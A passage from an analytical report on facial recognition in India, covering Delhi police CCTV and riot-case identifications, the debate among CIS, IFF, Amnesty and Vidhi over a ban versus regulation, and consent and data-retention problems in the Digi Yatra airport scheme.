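The researchers also observed meetings and requested information from the police under India's Right to Information law. The police had installed about 5,000 cameras by February 2018, none with money from the central government's fund for women's safety. They had access to another 175,000 through a scheme with residents, shops and other private owners. The police unit for crimes against women and children had no role in running the cameras.

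Private ownership affected who came under suspicion. At a meeting in a gated neighbourhood in south Delhi, residents and police officers discussed guards, drivers and domestic workers as potential criminals to be controlled with cameras. Police also described protest sites in central Delhi as key places to watch, and had put newly bought fish-eye cameras there.

The slum camps in the study had no cameras from the police or the state. Rathi and Tandon call this a "surveillance gap", and the people they interviewed wanted cameras at the entrances and exits to close at least part of it. Most of the women wanted more CCTV. Some poorer women hoped that footage would make the police believe their complaints or clear them of false accusations. One group of street sellers said officers regularly beat them and took them to the station for thefts they had not committed. Other women doubted that a recording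 would help if the police did not bother to investigate.

Many women thought that someone watched the camera feeds all the time and that this would prevent crime. The police told the researchers that the cameras prevented little or no crime and were mainly useful for investigating it. These women therefore supported the cameras partly because they misunderstood what the system did.

The study is good evidence that cameras can serve some people at the expense of others, but it can't show how common this is. The researchers chose interviewees for their relevance and found some officials through referrals, so the sample does not represent Delhi. Only 15 of the 50 interviewees were women speaking as members of the public. Some women declined to take part because they felt they knew too little about CCTV, so the sample may leave out the least informed. The researchers also did not map cameras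 across the city or test facial recognition, which officials at that time mostly discussed as a future addition.

*As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?* (2025), a Pulitzer Center investigation with The Wire, describes a 2021 study by the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, an Indian think tank. The study found that Delhi had more police stations relative to population in areas with government offices and in areas with a higher proportion of Muslims. Jai Vipra, who wrote the study, concluded that police facial recognition would "almost inevitably" affect Muslims disproportionately. That is plausible, but police stations are an indirect measure of where the software is used, and CIS's finding about slum camps is a reason not to assume that poor or heavily policed areas always have more cameras. Delhi Police told The Wire in 2025 that facial recognition was available on 10% of 6,630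 cameras, and that each district decided how to use it. A list of those cameras by neighbourhood would allow a much better test of Vipra's conclusion.

### Missing children and the 80% threshold

Results from Delhi's own system are sparse and hard to reconcile. The 2018 trial to trace missing children produced 10,617 matches, of which 3,202 led to verified identities and the rest were neither confirmed nor ruled out.

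The police told the Delhi High Court in 2018 that the facial recognition software was 2% accurate, according to Pulitzer Center. By August 2019 the figure was below 1%, according to Carnegie Endowment (2020). The Ministry of Women and Child Development admitted that the system could not reliably tell boys from girls. In January 2019 the judges said they had been told that the software had not helped to solve any cases.

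These statements may refer to different things. The trial covered missing-person cases from across India, while the judges were discussing more than 5,000 cases in Delhi. It is also unclear what the 2% was a percentage of. If it was the share of missing children whom the software found, the system was nearly useless for finding them, but the figure does not measure how often it named the wrong child. Children's faces also change quickly, so the results may not apply to adults.

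Innefu Labs, which supplies software to Delhi Police, advertises an accuracy of 99.7%. The Wire asked the police for an accuracy figure in several information requests, but they gave none. In 2022 they disclosed that they treat a similarity score above 80% as a positive match. They class anything lower as a false positive that needs corroborating evidence, so officers can still pursue those matches.

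NIST warns that each developer has its own scale and that a score is not the probability of a match, so 80% on Delhi's software could be stricter or looser than 80% on Amazon's Rekognition. This weakens the comparison critics draw with the ACLU's test, which also used an 80% setting when Rekognition wrongly matched the 28 members of Congress. The more serious problem is that the police have not said how many false matches their threshold produces.

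### The Delhi riot cases

The police used facial recognition after communal violence in north-east Delhi in February 2020. In March, the Home Minister told Parliament that the technology had identified 1,922 perpetrators. The police later said they had used it in more than 750 of the 758 riot cases.

More than 80% of the cases heard so far had ended in acquittal or discharge, according to press reports cited by the Pulitzer Center. That is a bad record for the prosecutions, but it does not measure how often the software was wrong, since a court may also acquit because witnesses change their accounts or because the evidence shows only that someone was present at a riot. The cases already heard may also differ from those still pending.

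One murder case shows more clearly how the police used the matches. Twenty-nine people were accused over the death of a head constable, Ratan Lal, and the investigating officer said that facial recognition and video enhancement tools had identified all of them. According to a defence lawyer, the police took faces from CCTV in nearby alleys and matched them against three videos shot by onlookers. Most of the accused lived in the area, so they would be expected to appear in the alley footage. The case against them depended on the match with the onlookers' videos, which compared images that were both taken in uncontrolled conditions.

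A man whom the investigation calls Ali spent more than four and a half years in jail before getting bail. His lawyer said that the stone-thrower in the onlooker's video wore different clothes from Ali in the CCTV footage. Another accused man, called Mohammed, spent about two years in jail and said that the man in the video was at least five inches taller than him. These are the defence's accounts. In several cases, the courts granted bail but left the reliability of the footage and its analysis to be decided at trial. By mid-2025, 27 of the 29 had bail and the court had discharged one.

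The official answer to such cases is that a match is only a lead. In a 2024 manual, the Bureau of Police Research and Development, the central body for police training, tells officers to run a riot suspect's picture through the software to gather leads. It also tells them to promptly hold identification parades, in which a witness tries to pick the suspect out of a line-up. The government's lawyer told the Supreme Court much the same in August 2026.

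This is the right way to use the technology, and NIST also says that investigators must review the candidates these searches return. It is doubtful that Delhi Police worked this way in the riot cases. The Wire examined court documents covering at least 50 accused people and found no identification parade for any of them. A prosecutor told the High Court that the video software was "sufficient to establish" the right person's identity, treating its output as proof. The manual came out four years after the riots, so practice may have improved. But the national syllabus for new sub-inspectors gives facial recognition one period out of 2,620, and the police did not answer The Wire's questions about the lack of parades.

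Checking a match is also difficult because the software picks out people who look alike, so an officer who compares the two photographs again may repeat its mistake. Independent evidence, such as a witness or phone records, is a much better check. Lawyers told The Wire that the police have no legal duty to disclose that facial recognition identified an accused person, so defendants have little chance to find out whether the police looked for such evidence.

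## Safeguards or a ban: Digi Yatra and other civil society groups

Parliament could require the police to tell defendants when facial recognition has picked them out. That would fix one problem in the Delhi riot cases, but CIS authors differ on whether new rules can make police use of the technology acceptable.

### Two answers from CIS

In their 2019 article, Rathi and Tandon considered three responses. The first was a set of rules for any technology, which would be stricter where the possible harm was greater. The second was a moratorium on live facial recognition. A British parliamentary committee had just called for one, and Rathi and Tandon thought India would be prudent to heed the call. Finally, they suggested that, given the Indian state's history of political surveillance, "a complete prohibition on FRT may not be too far-fetched".

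They endorsed the prohibition only tentatively, in the last line of a newspaper article, and did not say which uses it would cover. They objected that the technology works at a distance, without the person's knowledge, and that people can't easily stop a camera from capturing their faces. Those objections apply much more to street cameras than to a phone that unlocks for its owner. The point about political surveillance is about enforcement, because if officials have ignored limits before, they may ignore new ones.

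Two years later, Hickok and colleagues called for a legal framework instead. They listed 13 safeguards for policymakers to consider, and these are the main ones:

- **Impact assessments:** before buying or using a system, the government would assess the risks to people's data and human rights, and plan how to reduce them.
- **Notice:** people would learn when facial recognition is in use, how it works, how the operator stores their data and what rights they have.
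- **Consent:** the rules would define what counts as consent, including where cameras collect faces passively.
- **Purpose limits:** the law would restrict how officials may use and share a database, and which other databases they may connect to it.
- **Deletion:** operators would have to delete data after set periods, which could differ between faces that matched and faces that did not.
- **Opt-out:** people could refuse facial recognition except in cases that the law defines.
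- **Match standards:** the whole country would use one statistical standard for confirming a match. The law would also settle how much a match counts as evidence and what officials may do after one.
- **Audits and access:** operators would face audits and publish transparency reports, and individuals could see the records held on them, including past comparisons.

Hickok and colleagues outlined what a law should cover, but proposed no retention period, acceptable error rate or particular regulator. Some of the safeguards also fit policing badly. A street camera system could identify someone who had opted out only by measuring their face and checking it against a list of objectors, and a fugitive would refuse consent. Deletion, match standards and audits are more useful against the police because they don't depend on what the scanned person chooses. A national match standard would have to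 set an error rate rather than a score, because scores from different companies' software are not comparable.

Hickok and colleagues described bans in American cities such as San Francisco and Oakland but did not propose one for India. They wanted the law to define "the acceptable uses", which would let Parliament forbid others, such as live scanning at protests. The 2019 and 2021 positions are therefore closer than they first appear.

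### The case for a ban

Amnesty International, IFF and four other groups drafted an open letter in 2021 calling for a worldwide ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance or discriminatory targeted surveillance. More than 170 organisations had joined when Amnesty International (2021) announced it. The drafters wrote that "no technical or legal safeguards could ever fully eliminate the threat", according to the text on Access Now's *Ban Biometric Surveillance*.

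That sentence is probably true, but it does not show that a ban is needed. Few safeguards eliminate a threat, and states let police carry guns under rules that sometimes fail. To justify a ban, the campaigners must also show that the remaining harm outweighs the benefits. Their best reason for thinking it does is that people may stay away from protests if they know the police can identify them, even if officers follow every rule.

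Amnesty, IFF and ARTICLE 19, a free expression group, brought the campaign to Hyderabad, where they called for a total ban on using, developing, making, selling or exporting facial recognition for mass surveillance, by companies as well as the state. With volunteers' help, they mapped the visible outdoor cameras in two neighbourhoods and estimated that the cameras covered 53.7% of one and 62.7% of the other, according to ARTICLE 19's *India*. Amnesty also found footage of dozens of incidents between 2019 and 2021 in which the city's police told civilians to remove their masks and photographed them.

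The videos are good evidence that officers photographed people in the street without explaining why. The mapping is weaker evidence about facial recognition, because it measures how much ground the cameras could cover and doesn't show which feeds the police ran through the software. Two neighbourhoods also can't represent the whole city.

Amnesty also wrote to five companies about their work in India. Only Innefu Labs, which supplies Delhi Police, replied to the July 2021 letter. It said the agency using its software was "not under any obligation" to follow the company's terms. If so, a company's own policy will not restrain the police, but this supports a binding statute as much as a ban.

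IFF made a narrower argument in a submission of November 2022, which Anushka Jain summarises in *Read our response to the Niti Aayog's draft discussion paper*. IFF asked for a blanket ban on facial recognition by law enforcement and a ban on emotion recognition, which claims to read feelings from faces. For other public uses of facial recognition, it wanted a framework for deciding case by case.

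Jain gives two main reasons for treating the police differently. The first is that Indian policing is "inherently flawed", so any misuse would do disproportionate and irreversible damage to people's rights. The second is that the software will always make random errors, which more training can reduce but never remove. The second reason is weaker, because a trained program normally gives the same score whenever it compares the same two pictures, and eyewitnesses also make errors that nobody can eliminate. Better software will also weaken this objection, but it will strengthen the objection to surveillance because a more accurate network can follow more people.

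### The case for regulated use

NITI Aayog, the central government's policy think tank, has supported work on how to use facial recognition responsibly. In 2022 it released a draft of *Responsible AI for All* for public comment, with the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy as its partner. Vidhi's 2024 version carries a disclaimer that NITI Aayog funded the study but takes no responsibility for its opinions, so this version is better evidence of Vidhi's view than of government policy.

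Vidhi's researchers argue that efficiency alone does not justify facial recognition technology (FRT), even though automation can do existing work faster and more cheaply. They write that "at no time should FRT become mandatory". They recommend a data protection law, clear liability for harm, independent audits, and a human reviewer for doubtful cases. They also recommend that public bodies set up ethics committees and publish error rates for different groups of people.

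The consent condition, taken literally, would rule out scanning a crowd for suspects, which is close to the ban that IFF wants. The researchers probably did not intend this, because they also accept less transparency when the police need urgent surveillance to counter a security threat. They never fully reconcile the two positions. Jain's complaint that the 2022 draft failed to deal properly with police use is fair, and it still applies to much of the 2024 version. The detailed case study in both versions is an airport scheme. Unlike a protester in front of a police camera, airport passengers can choose whether to enrol, and a guard can check their documents if the software fails.

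NITI Aayog asked for comments by 30 November 2022. The digital rights group SFLC.in replied, as did IFF and a study group at Jawaharlal Nehru University (Singh, Kansra and colleagues 2022, *Recommendations and Suggestions on the NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*). The Data Security Council of India (DSCI 2025) broadly supported the recommendations but wanted further safeguards. No reply from CIS appears to be public, though it may have sent one privately.

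### Digi Yatra as a test of safeguards

Digi Yatra is an opt-in scheme that uses facial recognition to let passengers through Indian airports. Passengers enrol through an app, which stores a travel credential on their phone, and share the credential with their departure airport. Cameras at the checkpoints then match their faces against it. The scheme is a useful test of safeguards because its operators promised several that CIS wanted, and because it should be easier to regulate than policing.

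Hickok and colleagues recorded the promises in the Civil Aviation Ministry's policy of August 2018. Enrolment would be completely voluntary, and passengers would have to consent before anyone shared their facial data. The operator would delete that data within an hour of the flight's departure, and periodic audits would check compliance with data protection standards. Hickok and colleagues also noted early trials, including one at Delhi airport for which 2,605 passengers had registered by December 2019. Their account is brief and does not assess whether the promises were adequate. Most of the detailed criticism since then has come from IFF and Vidhi.

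#### Deletion and sharing

The one-hour promise was out of date by the time CIS published its report in August 2021. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy found that a March 2021 version of the policy gave airports 24 hours after departure to delete facial data. CIS could hardly have known about this version, since no official source had made it public, as Jain wrote in late 2022. The ministry's website still offered the 2018 text.

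The ministry told the press in April 2023 that airports deleted passengers' data within 24 hours. But according to *Digi Yatra* (2024), an article in The India Forum by Disha Verma of IFF, the policy also let airports keep "travel data", including the Digi Yatra credential, for 30 days. Even if the two periods cover different kinds of data, the ministry's statement was misleading because it referred to all of a passenger's data.

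Security exceptions are a bigger weakness. The 2021 version allowed the operator to change the deletion settings when security required it, and to share passenger data with any security or government agency under the protocols in force at the time. Jain found that even the 2018 policy provided for sharing without consent, a provision CIS did not mention. These clauses permit the function creep that CIS wanted purpose limits to prevent, so a passenger who agrees to a faster queue could also be giving the police a recent photograph. The clauses do not prove that any agency has received passenger data.

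#### Enrolment without consent

The scheme opened to passengers in December 2022 at Delhi, Varanasi and Bengaluru airports. Passengers soon complained that airport and security staff were scanning their faces and enrolling them without asking, or pressing them to join. Verma cites a survey by the polling platform LocalCircles of 21,000 domestic passengers flying from Delhi. It found that 29% had signed up without realising it, and only 15% had used the service knowing its benefits.

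LocalCircles polls its own registered users, so the 29% is not a reliable estimate for all passengers. The complaints are credible, however, because the people in charge largely accepted them. The India Forum reports that aviation minister Jyotiraditya Scindia and Digi Yatra Foundation chief executive Suresh Khadakbhavi both acknowledged the lack of consent and said that staff would receive training. The ministry had already told IFF in 2023 that the scheme was "not mandatory" and that passengers could use the manual gates.

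Consent also matters legally. Verma argues that Digi Yatra fails the privacy judgment's test because no statute authorises it and convenience cannot justify restricting a fundamental right. Vidhi's researchers treat enrolment as a voluntary agreement, and would apply the test if the scheme became mandatory in any way. Their view is reasonable for a passenger who downloads the app and understands the terms, but not for someone enrolled by a guard at the door, who made no agreement.

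Vidhi also objected that the written procedure let the "head of the family" consent for a spouse or dependent parents, and recommended asking each adult instead. It wanted passengers to opt in separately before the operator shares their data with businesses such as cab companies, and it wanted airports to keep the manual alternative permanently.

That alternative makes errors much less serious than in policing. Jain calculated that with a 2% failure rate, almost 1,900 of the 94,330 people who used Bengaluru airport on one day in October 2022 would have gone unverified. The calculation assumes both the 2% rate and that everyone used Digi Yatra. A failed match would normally send the passenger to a guard, which would delay them and might make them miss a flight, whereas a false match in a police search can lead to an arrest.

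#### Audits the public cannot read

The Digi Yatra Foundation, which runs the scheme, is a not-for-profit company set up in 2019. Public bodies hold 26% of its shares. Verma writes that the Foundation falls outside the Right to Information Act, which lets citizens demand records from public authorities. People can question the ministry about Digi Yatra, as IFF did, but they cannot use the Act to get the Foundation's records.

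Two government bodies carry out periodic security audits and certification. Verma reports that the public cannot see the results, partly because the government has exempted one of them, the national cyber-security agency CERT-In, from the Act. The audit promise that CIS recorded may therefore have been kept, but passengers cannot check. Hickok and colleagues asked for transparency reports alongside audits, which would help if the reports included the audit findings. Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy went further and recommended audits by non-governmental bodies and a complaints process with a right of appeal.

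In July 2024, Biometric Update's *Digi Yatra needs more individual control over data privacy, NITI Aayog argues* reported that the Digi Yatra Foundation had been making changes after concerns about secret enrolment and alleged data breaches. By then, the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) had asked the government to withdraw the scheme. That demand went further than the 2021 open letter, whose signatories singled out one-to-many identification, according to EPIC (2021), an American privacy group that joined the call.

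#### Expansion in 2026

The government is expanding Digi Yatra. In November 2026 it began trials for international passengers at Delhi, Mumbai, Bengaluru, Hyderabad, Chennai, Cochin and Amritsar, according to Hindustan Times' *Digi Yatra trials for international flyers begin at 7 airports* (2026). The trials are open to Indians with electronic passports on selected Air India and IndiGo flights, and participants must still go through immigration and document checks (Free Press Journal's *Digi Yatra Begins International Passenger Trials At 7 Indian Airports* (2026)).

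Lalitha (2026) reported in *Centre starts DigiYatra trial runs for international flyers in seven cities* that the trials should finish by the end of December and that the ministry plans to use passengers' feedback in a wider rollout in 2027. Passengers can report slow gates and confusing screens, but they cannot observe whether the operator deletes data on time or shares it with other agencies. An independent audit with published results would be much better evidence on both points, and the ministry could commission one before the rollout.

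Digi Yatra's record supports CIS's call for a statute more than it supports a ban on airport verification. The safeguards were mostly promises in a policy that the ministry could rewrite without telling passengers. A statute would make such changes harder and could give passengers a remedy. But the record also supports part of the campaigners' case about the police. If airport staff enrolled people without consent even though passengers could choose manual checks, it is reasonable to doubt that the police would follow similar rules with cameras that nobody can avoid.

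### Who CIS worked with

The 2021 report is the clearest case of CIS working with another organisation on facial recognition. Its title page names both CIS and the Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project at the University of Essex. It lists four authors and four reviewers without their affiliations, so it does not show whether Essex staff wrote any of the text or only reviewed it.

CIS's research by Hickok and colleagues cited IFF's legal notices about both versions of the national system's tender. It also cited the NCRB's reply to the first notice, which IFF had published and which contained the cabinet-approval argument that CIS then criticised. This is not evidence that the two organisations campaigned together.

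CIS is also missing from the organisations that signed three relevant statements:

- **Vaccination, April 2021:** IFF and the campaign group Rethink Aadhaar opposed plans to use Aadhaar-based facial recognition at Covid-19 vaccination centres. Internet Freedom Foundation's *Joint Statement* (2021) lists 16 organisations. An Ambika Tandon, presumably the CIS author, signed as an individual without giving an affiliation.
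- **The global call for a ban, 2021:** IFF helped to draft the letter, and other Indian groups such as the Aapti Institute and the Digital Empowerment Foundation signed it. CIS was not on Access Now's list when the group last updated it in December 2021.
- **Aadhaar, December 2025:** 54 organisations, including IFF, warned other countries against copying India's identity scheme, according to the list in Kafila's *Beware of Aadhaar* (2025). Amber Sinha signed as an individual from Tech Policy Press, and Ambika Tandon as one from the University of Cambridge. The statement is about biometric identity in general and does not call for a ban on facial recognition.

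Individual signatures do not commit CIS, particularly when the signatories gave other affiliations. Its absence from the lists also does not mean that it disagreed with the statements. An organisation may be missing from a joint letter because nobody asked it to sign or because it prefers to publish its own research.
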